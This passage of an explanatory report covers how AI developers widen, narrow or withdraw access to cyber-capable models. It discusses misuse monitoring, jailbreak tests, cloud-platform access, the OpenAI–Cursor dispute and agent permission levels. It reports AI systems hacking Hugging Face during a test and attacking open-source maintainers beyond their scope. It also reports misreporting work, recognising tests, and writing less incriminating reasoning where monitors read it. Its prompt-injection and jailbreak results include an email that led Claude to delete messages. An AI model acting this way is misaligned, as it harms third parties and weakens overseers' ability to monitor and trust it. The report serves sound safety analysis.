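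The share of these accounts that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that year to 56% in the second. Anthropic takes this as evidence that AI is making attackers more dangerous. Better detection could explain part of the rise, because the sample includes only attackers Anthropic caught and could describe in detail.

The study also suggests that some common warning signs are poor ones. The least skilled attackers used about 16 different techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, so counting techniques hardly separates them. The interface they used (a chat page, the API or Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent) did not separate them either. The most dangerous attackers had built systems that let the model carry out successive stages of an attack with little human help. The attackers in a state-sponsored spying campaign that Anthropic disrupted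 in November 2025 used about the same number of techniques as many medium-risk attackers, but Anthropic's risk-scoring method, which includes other factors, gave the campaign the maximum score of 100.

Monitoring also catches misuse that doesn't involve hacking. Anthropic (2025) describes fraud cases that include a romance scam bot and a shop for stolen payment cards. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers December 2025 to August 2026 and adds cases of surveillance of dissidents, propaganda, weapons development and biological misuse. In one case, a group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage had targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The report is a selection of notable cases and doesn't estimate how common misuse is, so readers can't tell from it what share Anthropic catches.

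In another case, criminals used a stolen API key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Their requests would have appeared under the victim's account, so a customer's clean record offers limited reassurance. If the victim had replaced its keys every seven days, as the Cyber Verification Program requires, the thieves would have lost access within a week unless they also stole the new key.

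Anthropic found one case of distillation but no other misuse of Fable or Mythos in that period. This is encouraging, but by the end of August Fable had been out for less than three months, including its suspension in June, and Mythos users were a small, vetted group. Criminals also had less reason to try to bypass Fable's safeguards while Anthropic's older models still met their needs.

Investigating cases like these takes skilled staff, and Anthropic wants to automate the work. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap sets a target of 1 January 2027 for a system that investigates attacks with little or no human involvement, starting with possible cyberattacks on some of the company's products. Such a system could follow up far more flags than people can. If it could also close accounts without a person's approval, it would need a much lower false alarm rate than the detector in the calculation above,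 because no one would catch its mistakes before they affected customers.

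## Deciding when to widen, narrow or withdraw access

A developer that monitors its approved users has a record of what they have done with a model. To decide whether to give more people access, it must estimate what those people will do, and a record without incidents is only one kind of evidence. The developer can also test whether its safeguards hold, count how often they block legitimate work, and watch for outside changes, such as repaired software or a rival's release.

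### How much a clean record proves

If n independent uses of a model produce no incident, the true rate of incidents is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To derive it, call the true rate p. Each use passes without incident with probability 1 − p, so n uses all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The limit is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

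(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

The earlier calculation for Project Glasswing is an example of this rule. Even with 200 well-behaved organisations, the misuse rate could still be 3/200, or 1.5%.

If a pilot completes 100,000 tasks without an incident, the true incident rate could still be as high as 3 in 100,000. At that rate, a public release handling 10 million tasks a day would produce 300 incidents a day. This is an upper limit, and the pilot's results are also consistent with zero incidents. To lower the limit to one incident a day, the developer would need 30 million tasks without an incident, which is three days of public use.

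The rule also helps a developer choose the size of the next stage. If that stage has k times as many tasks as the pilot, the expected number of incidents in it is at most about 3k, however large the pilot was. Doubling the number of tasks risks up to about six incidents, and multiplying it by 100 risks up to about 300. A developer might accept six incidents if each is a spam campaign that it can shut down, but not if each could disable a hospital. When the possible harm is that severe, the developer needs evidence beyond a clean record to justify even a modest expansion.

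The limit is usually higher than 3/n, because developers count only the incidents they detect. If monitoring catches one incident in ten, the limit in the example rises tenfold, to 3,000 a day. The tasks are also rarely independent. If 200 organisations ran all 100,000 tasks, and each organisation is either honest or not, the effective sample size for deliberate misuse is closer to 200 than to 100,000.

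OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, its most capable general-purpose model when it came out in September 2026, illustrate how hard it can be to detect misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's own programming tasks. But OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, the working text a model writes before it answers. OpenAI's monitors read that text, so some of the drop in flags could come from poorer detection. OpenAI says that the evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which it told the model to avoid the monitors, and that Astra broke restrictions less often overall.

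A clean record also applies only to the people, model and safeguards that produced it. The count should restart when the developer retrains the model or admits a different kind of user. An attacker who discovers a jailbreak during a pilot can also save it for the public release, and a criminal with an approved account can behave well until a valuable target appears. The rule of three assumes a constant incident rate, so it can't account for any of this.

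### Tests, false blocks and outside changes

Testing safeguards avoids some of these problems because the developer attacks them instead of waiting for someone else to. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. This is a large improvement, but an attacker needs only one success. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past Astra, five attempts would give about a 36% chance of at least one success. The same calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol, using its 41% failure rate, gives 93%. An attacker would also have to get past classifiers and account monitoring, which repeated attempts are likely to trigger.

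Test results can also get worse from one version to the next. OpenAI reruns old jailbreaks on new models and uses automated attackers to search for new ones. In November, it found in early tests that GPT-6.2 Astra was less resistant to jailbreaks than GPT-6 Astra, and it adjusted what the newer model refuses. A developer therefore can't rely on the previous model's results when releasing a new one.

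False blocks help show how much legitimate work is held back when access stays narrow. In August, many cyber defenders were facing high refusal rates from the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted, including in long-running tasks and work unrelated to security.

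A developer can reduce false blocks by blocking fewer requests of every kind, so a fall in false blocks doesn't by itself show that wider access is safe. The developer also has to report how many harmful requests get through. OpenAI says Astra improved on both measures over GPT-5.6 Sol, but its safety overview gives no figures for the improvement.

Outside changes can make a capability less dangerous or make withholding it less useful. OpenAI's researchers used its security model GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla rated as high severity, and to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel. Repairing these flaws weakens the case for restricting a model that can find them, but accounts differ on how far the repairs had progressed. CNA reports that Mozilla had begun releasing fixes and that OpenAI had sent 304 critical Linux findings to maintainers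 with proposed patches. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, relaying CyberScoop, reports that all the flaws had patches. Neither account reports how many users had installed the patches.

Some security researchers also argue that the limits on Daybreak Blue put defenders at a disadvantage against attackers who use downloadable models with the safeguards removed. This is a good reason to give defenders any capability those models have, but it doesn't justify releasing a much stronger model. Treating a rival's release as a reason to widen access carries a similar danger, because two companies that each cite the other's last release can both keep widening access without improving their safeguards.

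### The Astra models from August to November 2026

After OpenAI announced in August that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, it delayed parts of the model's development and release. It also paused some training for two weeks in response to the Hugging Face break-in, which its own agents had carried out during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI used the pause to isolate its training systems, control their network connections and expand monitoring. It kept some larger training runs for future versions of Astra on hold longer, and restarted the main one on 28 August.

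On 1 September, OpenAI rated Astra as Critical. The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known flaws into exploits. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. The flaws were in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. During the test, Astra found two unreported flaws and used them in an exploit. In outside testing, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

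OpenAI nevertheless concluded that its safeguards were good enough for a release. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, it gave models very hard tasks and a tempting chance to break into the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to break in 56% of the time, and Astra never did. If OpenAI ran 100 such tests, for example, the rule of three would again allow a true rate of up to 3% for Astra. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that independent testers did find Astra going beyond its scope, including attempting to attack the maintainers of open-source software. A good result on one test of scope therefore doesn't guarantee a good result on another.

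OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak, and paying ChatGPT users and API customers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that even this short wait frustrated users, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised.

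OpenAI handled Astra's advanced cyber features separately. It planned to give them to a small group of testers, then expand access through Daybreak Blue. But at the end of November, Blue customers without Red approval still had standard safeguards on Astra. Either the promised expansion had not reached most Blue customers or OpenAI had reversed it.

In late September, OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company said the model fell short at "staying within scope and authorization" and in how it reported its work to users, according to Bloomberg (2026). OpenAI also briefly paused training of its most capable models and resumed only after cutting off their internet access.

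OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, also with a Critical rating. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that in an internal test on recent Chrome flaws, the new model ran an attacker's code in 53.5% of attempts, up from 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI tightened the default restrictions and acknowledged that this made the model less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work. It planned to offer fewer refusals only to Daybreak Red customers. The public got a stronger general model with less help in cybersecurity, which shows that a developer can widen access to a model while narrowing access to one of its capabilities.

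It is harder to see what had changed since OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the system card's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends), but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. This resembles one of the two faults that led OpenAI to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. The fault may be much milder in GPT-6.2 Astra, but OpenAI did not say how much of it would be too much, so readers can't tell whether the newer model passed a test that GPT-6.1 Astra had failed.

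### GPT-6 Cyber and its predecessor

On 5 November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, which it rates as Critical, to selected Daybreak Red customers and said that all approved Red customers would get it over the coming weeks. On the same day, it opened the older GPT-5.6-Cyber, which has the lower rating of High, to every Red customer.

This resembles the GPT-2 schedule of 2019. The advantage is that OpenAI has already seen how customers use the older model. But that model is no less dangerous because a stronger one exists. Opening it more widely is safer only if defenders have used the months since August to fix the flaws it can find, or if OpenAI has learned to catch misuse more reliably.

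OpenAI also trained the new model to stay within the scope researchers set, according to its *GPT‑6 Cyber*. In a test with tempting targets outside the task, the model stayed within bounds 99.93% of the time, up from 94.49% for GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?*. Violations fell from about 55 in 1,000 attempts to fewer than one. OpenAI also added identity and account security requirements, continuous monitoring, and a rule that limits high-risk tools to approved network addresses.

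These results support giving GPT-6 Cyber to more customers, because they suggest honest testers are less likely to attack the wrong machine by accident. They are much weaker evidence about dishonest customers, who would tell the model that their real target is within scope.

### Expiry, narrowing and removal

Narrowing access only limits future use. A customer who loses Red Team Access after a month still has every exploit the model wrote during that month. A developer should therefore require stronger evidence before widening access than before narrowing it.

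The least confrontational method is to let access expire, so that the customer has to show again that it qualifies and the developer doesn't have to accuse anyone. Anthropic makes some credentials expire, but its help page gives no end date for approval under the Cyber Verification Program itself. Suppose that Tallow Security, the invented testing firm, loses both of its certified testers and turns to selling antivirus software. It no longer has the staff or the work that qualified it for Red Team Access, but nothing on the help page requires it to reapply. Yearly renewal would catch this, but it would add reviews for a team that already can't handle all its Red Team applications on time.

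OpenAI narrowed access for accounts it considers high-risk by training Astra to refuse a broader range of potentially risky cyber requests from them. This lets the company respond to weak evidence without closing an account, which matters because most flags are wrong. But *Path to Astra* does not say whether OpenAI tells these users about the change. If it doesn't, an honest researcher in this group might blame the model for the extra refusals, without realising that their risk rating is wrong and needs correcting.

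Removal ends special access altogether. Anthropic can "review, narrow, or withdraw" that access at any time, at its sole discretion, if it sees activity that violates its policies. One stated ground is using the programme to serve customers without separate approval. If Tallow used its new access to test a client's website before getting that approval, Anthropic could remove Tallow from the programme even if the client had agreed to every test. A government can also force a developer to withdraw a model from everyone, as happened with Fable 5 in June.

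### Who can appeal

Anthropic's help page doesn't describe any way for a customer that loses access to appeal. A new application would be a poor substitute because it lets the customer provide better credentials but doesn't necessarily address the activity that led to the removal. Some suspended OpenAI API customers can at least ask support staff to restore access.

In a fair appeal, the customer would get the reason for the decision, a chance to respond, and a review by someone who did not make it. Developers have cause to be careful about giving detailed reasons, because an attacker can learn from them what to avoid next time. They could name the type of activity and the dates without revealing how they detected it. For Tallow, "unapproved client work on 14 January" would be enough to find the mistake, and a criminal would learn very little from it about the classifiers.

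If the developer suspects that a thief is using an account, it should suspend the account first and hear the appeal afterwards. But the account may belong to a security team that is responding to an attack and can't wait long for a decision, so a suspension without a deadline for review could do more harm than the activity that prompted it.

### Stated conditions and discretion

Developers have published much more exact conditions for their customers than for themselves.

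| Change in access | What the company has said would bring it about |
|---|---|
| A customer keeps Anthropic's Defense Access after 15 December | Phishing-resistant logins and no long-lived API keys |
| A customer over its limit of Red Team users regains access | The number of users falls back within the limit |
| Astra's advanced cyber features reach Daybreak Blue | Access expands after the first testers, with no date or required test result |
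| GPT-6 Cyber reaches all approved Daybreak Red customers | Expansion "over the coming weeks" |
| OpenAI restarts its large training run | New safety and security requirements, described only in general terms |

OpenAI publishes what makes a model Critical, and it delayed Astra on that basis, but it has not published a measurable standard for the safeguards. *Path to Astra* concludes that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" and reports test results, but it does not specify what results would have been too poor for a release. Fried (2026) reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that OpenAI also declined to say when the broad release would come. Anthropic's release of Fable 5 in June had the same gap.

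A company has good reason to keep some discretion, because it can't list every danger in advance. A model that meets all the written conditions may still do something alarming in its last week of testing, and if meeting the conditions automatically triggered release, the company would have to release it anyway.

Discretion over access leaves room for commercial pressure. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra days before Anthropic's stock market debut, while raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Nothing public shows that either affected the decision, but outsiders can't check without a published condition for release.

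A developer could get most of the benefit of both approaches by publishing minimum conditions and keeping the right to be stricter. In September, for example, OpenAI could have said that Daybreak Blue would get Astra's cyber features once the model refused 95% of the requests in its jailbreak tests and outside testers found no serious violations of scope. An attacker would learn little from this, because the figure doesn't show which requests get through.

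A fixed pass mark may become less reliable as models improve. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested, and thezvi argues that a similar score on a later model may therefore mean the developer is losing ground. Unless the developer keeps making its tests more realistic and says publicly when it changes them, a later model could reach the same pass mark without being as safe.

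## Access through cloud platforms and other companies' products

A model developer can most easily check customers who have accounts with it, but many people use a model through several other companies. For example, a small software firm might rent an Anthropic model through Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers models from several developers, and use it in a tool that scans software for flaws. If a hospital buys that tool, Anthropic may have no direct contact with the hospital.

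Anthropic then knows less about each request. When OpenAI expanded its security programme in April 2026, it warned that it may see less of the user, the environment and the purpose of a request on outside platforms. In the hospital's case, Amazon knows that the software firm pays for the cloud account, but only the firm knows which customer is running a scan. The tool also turns a click on "scan" into instructions written by the firm, so Anthropic has to guess what the hospital wants. Only the hospital's staff know whether the software being scanned is theirs, and whether it runs on a spare test machine or one that keeps patients alive.

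A thief who subscribed to the same tool to look for flaws in the hospital's software could produce an identical request. If the firm attached a safety identifier to each request, Anthropic could see that the two requests came from different users, but not which user was the thief.

### Three ways to serve customers

Anthropic limits the access an approved firm can pass on. Firms in its Cyber Verification Program need separate approval for client work. Each approval covers one service or product, and the rules depend on how directly the firm's customers can use the model. The table compares Anthropic's help page in late October 2026 with the version of 2 December.

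| Category | What the customer can do | Late October | 2 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed service | Receive finished work from the firm's staff, without using the model | Open for applications | Open for applications |
| Constrained product | Use a tool built on the model, without directing the model or seeing its raw output | Closed, but firms could register interest | Open for Defense Access, with data retention |
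| Unconstrained product | Use any other product, such as one that lets customers prompt the model | Closed, but firms could register interest | Closed |

Tallow Security, the invented testing firm, would offer a managed service. Its testers would run Claude on a client's website, check the results and send the client a report. To get approval, Tallow has to explain how the service runs, who operates the model and what clients receive. It also has to name a security contact and a company officer who signs off on the application. Anthropic aims to decide in about a week.

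In October, Anthropic defined a managed service as work on code and systems that the customer owns or operates. Tallow's testers can ask a client to prove that it owns or operates them before work starts, so the testers can check the purpose and environment that Anthropic can't see. By December, Anthropic had added that the firm's staff must review what the customer receives.

If Tallow sold a scanner that clients ran themselves, Anthropic would treat it as a product, even if clients could only start it and change its settings. The December rules allow constrained products only for defensive work, so Tallow could not sell a tool that writes exploits at the press of a button. Its testers could still apply to write exploits for clients as a managed service.

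A constrained product must also have data retention turned on, whereas some organisations can use the programme internally with zero data retention. The stricter rule makes sense because Anthropic has checked the firm but not its product's users, and may need the records to find out what those users did.

Anthropic also tries to limit approval to whoever operates the model. A company that relies on outside testers can't get Red Team Access on their behalf, so the testing firm has to apply. A firm that uses the programme internally can still serve customers from a separate workspace with standard safeguards. A Team plan doesn't allow this separation, so the firm needs Anthropic's approval to serve customers from that account.

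### Why prompts and raw output matter

A customer who can write their own prompts for the model has, in effect, the same access as the firm. Suppose Tallow offered a chat box connected to a version of Claude with relaxed safeguards. Anyone with a subscription could ask it to attack any machine, and Anthropic's checks on Tallow would not cover that person. If Tallow offered a fixed tool instead, customers could use the model only for the tasks Tallow chose.

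Showing customers the model's raw output carries risks even if they can't type a prompt. While confirming a flaw, the model may write a working attack, which the firm would leave out of a finished report. A customer could also collect the model's unedited answers to train a copycat model. Every scanner has to accept code from its users, who can hide instructions to the model in that code. Even if the model follows those instructions, the users gain little unless they can see its answer.

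A constrained product can still be misused despite these limits. Someone who uploads stolen code gets a list of its flaws, which helps an attacker even without exploits. The product maker therefore has to check that customers own what they scan, and software may do this less well than a tester who talks to the client.

The limits also rule out some helpful products. A small hospital responding to a break-in at night may have questions that no fixed tool anticipates. It could apply for Defense Access itself, but it would need a staff member who knew how to use it.

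For coding tools and other apps that let people prompt Claude, Anthropic can verify users itself instead of relying on the product maker. The user gets an enrolment link from the platform, signs in to Anthropic's Verification Portal and applies for Defense Access or Red Team Access. If Anthropic approves the application, the user turns on the tier for their profile on that platform. Anthropic then knows who has the relaxed safeguards, but it still depends on the platform to apply them to the right person. This method works only on platforms that support it, and Specialized Access isn't available through it.

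### Linking cloud accounts and the gap on Amazon Bedrock

Customers of the large cloud platforms also apply through the Verification Portal. They create a free Anthropic account and link their cloud account to it, which requires an administrator to prove control of the cloud account. Anthropic can then match the cloud account to an organisation it has checked.

| Platform | What the customer enters | How the administrator proves control |
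|---|---|---|
| Amazon (Claude Platform on AWS and Bedrock) | 12-digit account number | Creates a verification role in the account |
| Google Cloud | Project ID | Runs a command that Anthropic supplies |
| Microsoft Foundry | Subscription ID and directory ID | Deploys a Claude model, then runs commands that Anthropic supplies |

Customers can link up to ten Google projects or Amazon accounts. After approval, they can add an account without applying again if they link it to the same Anthropic organisation. Access to Mythos models starts about five business days after approval.

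Linking identifies the organisation but not the individual user. Customers can limit who gets the relaxed safeguards by keeping each tier in its own cloud account, as Anthropic recommends.

On Google's Agent Platform, the customer also has to accept a safety addendum and turn on data sharing with Anthropic, separately for each model and location it uses.

By default, the Cyber Verification Program requires that people can review the flags that automated systems raise, but Amazon Bedrock did not yet support this. At the start of December, Anthropic therefore offered the programme on Bedrock only to organisations with an exemption from data retention. A bank without an exemption could not join through Bedrock, even if it was willing to let Anthropic's reviewers read its flagged requests.

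Anthropic plans to admit more Bedrock customers through Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, under which the customer's staff review the alerts, so Anthropic's reviewers don't need to read anything on Bedrock. Until then, customers could ask Anthropic for an exemption or use Claude Platform on AWS, a separate service on Amazon's cloud where all three tiers were available. The gap in access on Bedrock came from limits in its software, which customers could not fix by having better credentials.

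### Unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview

Outsiders can also gain access through suppliers with whom developers share their models. On 21 April 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum were using Claude Mythos Preview without permission. They had gained access two weeks earlier, on the day Anthropic announced the model's limited release. The report cited documents and an unnamed person familiar with the matter. The group used the model regularly but not for cybersecurity, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026).

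Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It works with a few such vendors to develop its models. At the time, it had found no breach outside the vendor's environment and no sign that its own systems were compromised, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*.

If Bloomberg's source was right, Anthropic's limit of about 50 organisations failed on the first day. Better vetting of those organisations would not have helped, because the group came in through a supplier. Classifiers for detecting cyberattacks would also have caught little if the group avoided security work. A developer has to look for unusual logins to detect such users. It can also make intrusion harder by requiring its suppliers to use the same secure logins and managed devices as its most trusted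 customers.

### OpenAI and Cursor

A model developer may also distrust the company that makes the product. Cursor is a programming tool that lets users choose between models from several developers. Shah and Kalia report that SpaceX agreed in June 2026 to buy Cursor's maker, Anysphere, for $60 billion in shares and completed the purchase in August. SpaceX also owns xAI, which develops the Grok models and competes with OpenAI.

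On 28 August, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November and would not provide future models, including Astra, before then. The contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of owner. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI explained that it could not be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms of service. It accused Twitter, now part of SpaceX, of breaking a contract after Elon Musk bought the company. It also pointed out that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms.

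Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, replied that his company had trusted OpenAI "to be neutral infrastructure for our business". He said OpenAI accounted for about 5% of Cursor's user traffic, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*.

OpenAI was plausibly acting for safety. Many people use its models through companies like Cursor, so OpenAI has to rely on those companies to follow the rules. After warning about Astra's cyber capability earlier that month, OpenAI argued that the new model made it more accountable for how partners used its technology. It also gave the longest notice the contract allowed. Competition with Cursor alone doesn't explain the timing well, since OpenAI had supplied the company for nearly four years and what had changed was Cursor's owner.

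But SpaceX was also a stronger competitor. It bought Cursor to get a coding agent that could compete with OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, and it was already training a model with Cursor, according to Fortune (2026). IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argues that the decision turned access to models into "a competitive instrument" and strengthened Codex. OpenAI's statement lists broken contracts but no case of anyone using its models through Cursor to cause harm. A contract term that bars customers from training rival models on OpenAI's outputs, for example, protects OpenAI's business as well as its control over dangerous capabilities.

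Even the exceptions fit both explanations. Cursor's users could still have used OpenAI's models in the tool with their own API keys. OpenAI would then have had an account for each of them, which would have helped it monitor misuse. It would also have gained direct customers at a competitor's expense.

Anthropic's response doesn't settle the question either. Hours after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said it would provide more computing capacity for Claude on Cursor, according to Business Today's *OpenAI vs Elon Musk*. So a developer with a similar interest in safety was willing to supply a company SpaceX owned. But Anthropic also had a business interest in taking OpenAI's place, and was reportedly paying SpaceX $1.25 billion a month to use its data centres.

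OpenAI did not cut off access at the November deadline. On 2 December, it announced a new agreement that keeps its models in the tool, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that the tool now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. OpenAI credited technical progress by both companies and said the agreement included stronger protections on the use of its models and their outputs. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* reports that neither company disclosed the financial terms.

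The past violations OpenAI cited in August were the same in December, so either the new protections reassured it or its commercial interests had changed. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* notes that OpenAI has not explained the reversal or described the protections in detail. It relays TechCrunch's suggestions that OpenAI wanted more revenue before its stock market debut and that SpaceX hoped to gain OpenAI as a data centre customer, but nothing confirms either. If OpenAI had said in August which protections it needed from SpaceX, outsiders could now compare them with what it got.

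## Widening an agent's permissions as it proves reliable

A customer with access to a model must still decide what the model may do by itself. A chat model only produces text, but an agent can delete a folder or send an email before anyone has checked its work. Customers control this with a permission mode, a setting that determines which actions an agent may take without asking. Many start with a strict mode and switch to a looser one once the agent has worked well for a while. This is staged access on a smaller scale, except that the customer decides when to move to the next stage.

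### Five steps from reading to working unattended

Most coding and browser agents offer some version of these steps, although products name and combine them differently.

| Step | What the agent may do | Remaining checks | What typically goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read only | Read files or web pages and answer questions | A person makes every change | The agent reads a password or gives bad advice |
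| Propose and wait | Suggest a command or an edit | A person approves each one | People approve without reading |
| Act freely within a list | Take listed actions, such as editing files in one folder | A person approves anything else | The list allows too much |
| Act under an automatic reviewer | Take other actions if a separate model or classifier approves | A person steps in after repeated refusals | The reviewer treats a vague request as permission |
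| Act unattended | Start and finish work with nobody available to answer questions | Technical limits, any automatic reviewer, and inspection afterwards | A mistake continues until someone looks |

OpenAI's Codex builds these steps from two settings, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. A sandbox limits which files and networks the agent can reach, and an approval policy determines when the agent has to stop and ask. Vaughan's *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026) lists three sandbox modes: read-only, writing within the project folder (the default), and full access. The first two block network access.

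Even an agent that can only read files may come across passwords or API keys. Codex's default settings let it read most of the computer, because programming tools depend on files outside the project. This is one reason to keep the agent's network access blocked.

A list of action types approved in advance reduces how often an agent must ask for permission, but actions on the list can still cause harm. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that inserts malicious code into a formatting program stored in the project folder. When the user next saves a file, their editor may run that program outside the sandbox.

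Users also write lists that allow far too much. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let it run some commands without asking, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). About 5% allowed any command. Another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is almost as permissive, because a Python program can delete files too.

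Anthropic has gradually made it easier to leave agents unattended. Its office agent, Claude Cowork, gained scheduled tasks in February 2026, and since July these can run even when all the customer's devices are offline, according to Anthropic's *Release notes*. A person can still check unattended work before it takes effect. For example, OpenAI's Daybreak Defense Factory uses agents to investigate software flaws and write fixes, but engineers review and test them before adding them to the product, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s Daybreak brings AI agents to security testing and vulnerability fixes* (2026).

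Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the user's role, from operator to observer, and treat autonomy as a design choice separate from capability. A company can therefore keep its strongest model in read-only mode or give a weak one full access. Users also have a say in this choice. As the wide permission lists in Claude Code show, a user can undo a cautious default with a single rule.

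### The Claude for Chrome pilot

Anthropic let more people use its browser agent and gave the agent more permissions. The agent can read pages, click buttons and fill in forms using the customer's own logins. The main risk is prompt injection through instructions hidden in a page or email. The dates and permissions up to December 2025 come from Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* and its announcement of the pilot.

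| Date | Who had access | Permissions and features |
|---|---|---|
| 26 August 2025 | 1,000 subscribers to the Max plan | Asks before high-risk actions, with an experimental autonomous mode |
| 16 September 2025 | 10,000 Max subscribers | Longer tasks that continue when the user switches tabs |
| 29 September 2025 | Everyone left on the Max waitlist | Work across several tabs |
| 24 November 2025 | All Max subscribers | Scheduled tasks, and carrying out an approved plan without further questions |
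| 18 December 2025 | All paid plans | Control from Claude Code and the desktop app |
| Second half of 2026 | All paid plans, as a finished product | Automatic approval of actions by default |

Before the pilot, Anthropic tested 123 cases of prompt injection covering 29 attack scenarios. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new defences and 11.2% with them, according to *Piloting Claude for Chrome*. In one successful attack, an email claimed that the user's messages had to be deleted for security reasons, and Claude deleted them without asking. Anthropic also tested four types of attack specific to browsers, such as instructions in invisible form fields. The new defences cut the success rate of those attacks from 35.7% to 0%.

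Willison (2025) called an 11.2% attack success rate "still a catastrophic failure rate", and he was right about agents acting alone. If each attack had an independent 11.2% chance of success, an agent that met six would have about a 51% chance of falling for at least one. But Anthropic ran these tests in autonomous mode, and most of the pilot's protection came from other safeguards. By default, Claude asked before buying, publishing or sharing personal data. Anthropic also blocked financial websites and asked for testers without sensitive setups.

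The release notes for the two September expansions list new features but no test results. In November, Anthropic published new figures and said improvements to its safeguards had informed its decision to admit all Max subscribers. The company used a harder test, in which an automated attacker combined techniques known to work and had 100 attempts in each environment. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 7.6% of the time with the old safeguards and 1.4% with the new ones.

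Anthropic later switched to stronger attacks written by professional testers. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that these succeeded 16.7% of the time against Opus 4.5 with the best safeguards of November 2025, compared with 1.4% in the earlier test. The two tests differ in other ways, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the low rate in November clearly depended on which attacks Anthropic had tried. With the current safeguards, none of the new attacks succeeded against Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5. Those rates may also rise when attackers find new methods.

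### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how much freedom people give agents. The company analysed 998,481 actions by agents that its customers had built on the API, along with sessions in Claude Code. The API data cover many kinds of agent, but Anthropic can't reliably tell which requests belong to the same job. In Claude Code it can follow a whole session, though most of the work there is programming. Claude classified the data because privacy rules kept staff from reading them directly.

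Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with about 10 sessions. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that people move from approving every action to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

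This is plausible, but the data fit other explanations too. The approval figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the February study had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more trusting from the start. The reasons for interrupting also have little to do with danger. The most common were to supply missing technical information or corrections (32%) and because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Experienced users are evidently paying some attention, but that doesn't mean they would notice a dangerous command.

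People also supervised difficult work less closely. On the API, a person was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. These figures are upper limits because Claude sometimes mistakenly identified human involvement. In Claude Code, the agent partly made up for the reduced supervision by asking for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

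The longest periods of independent work also grew. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted at least about 25 minutes in early October 2025 and over 45 minutes by January, while the typical turn stayed at about 45 seconds. The increase was smooth, without jumps when new models came out, so users were apparently giving more freedom to models that could already have handled it. This supports Feng and colleagues' view that autonomy is separate from capability.

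### Replacing approval with automatic review

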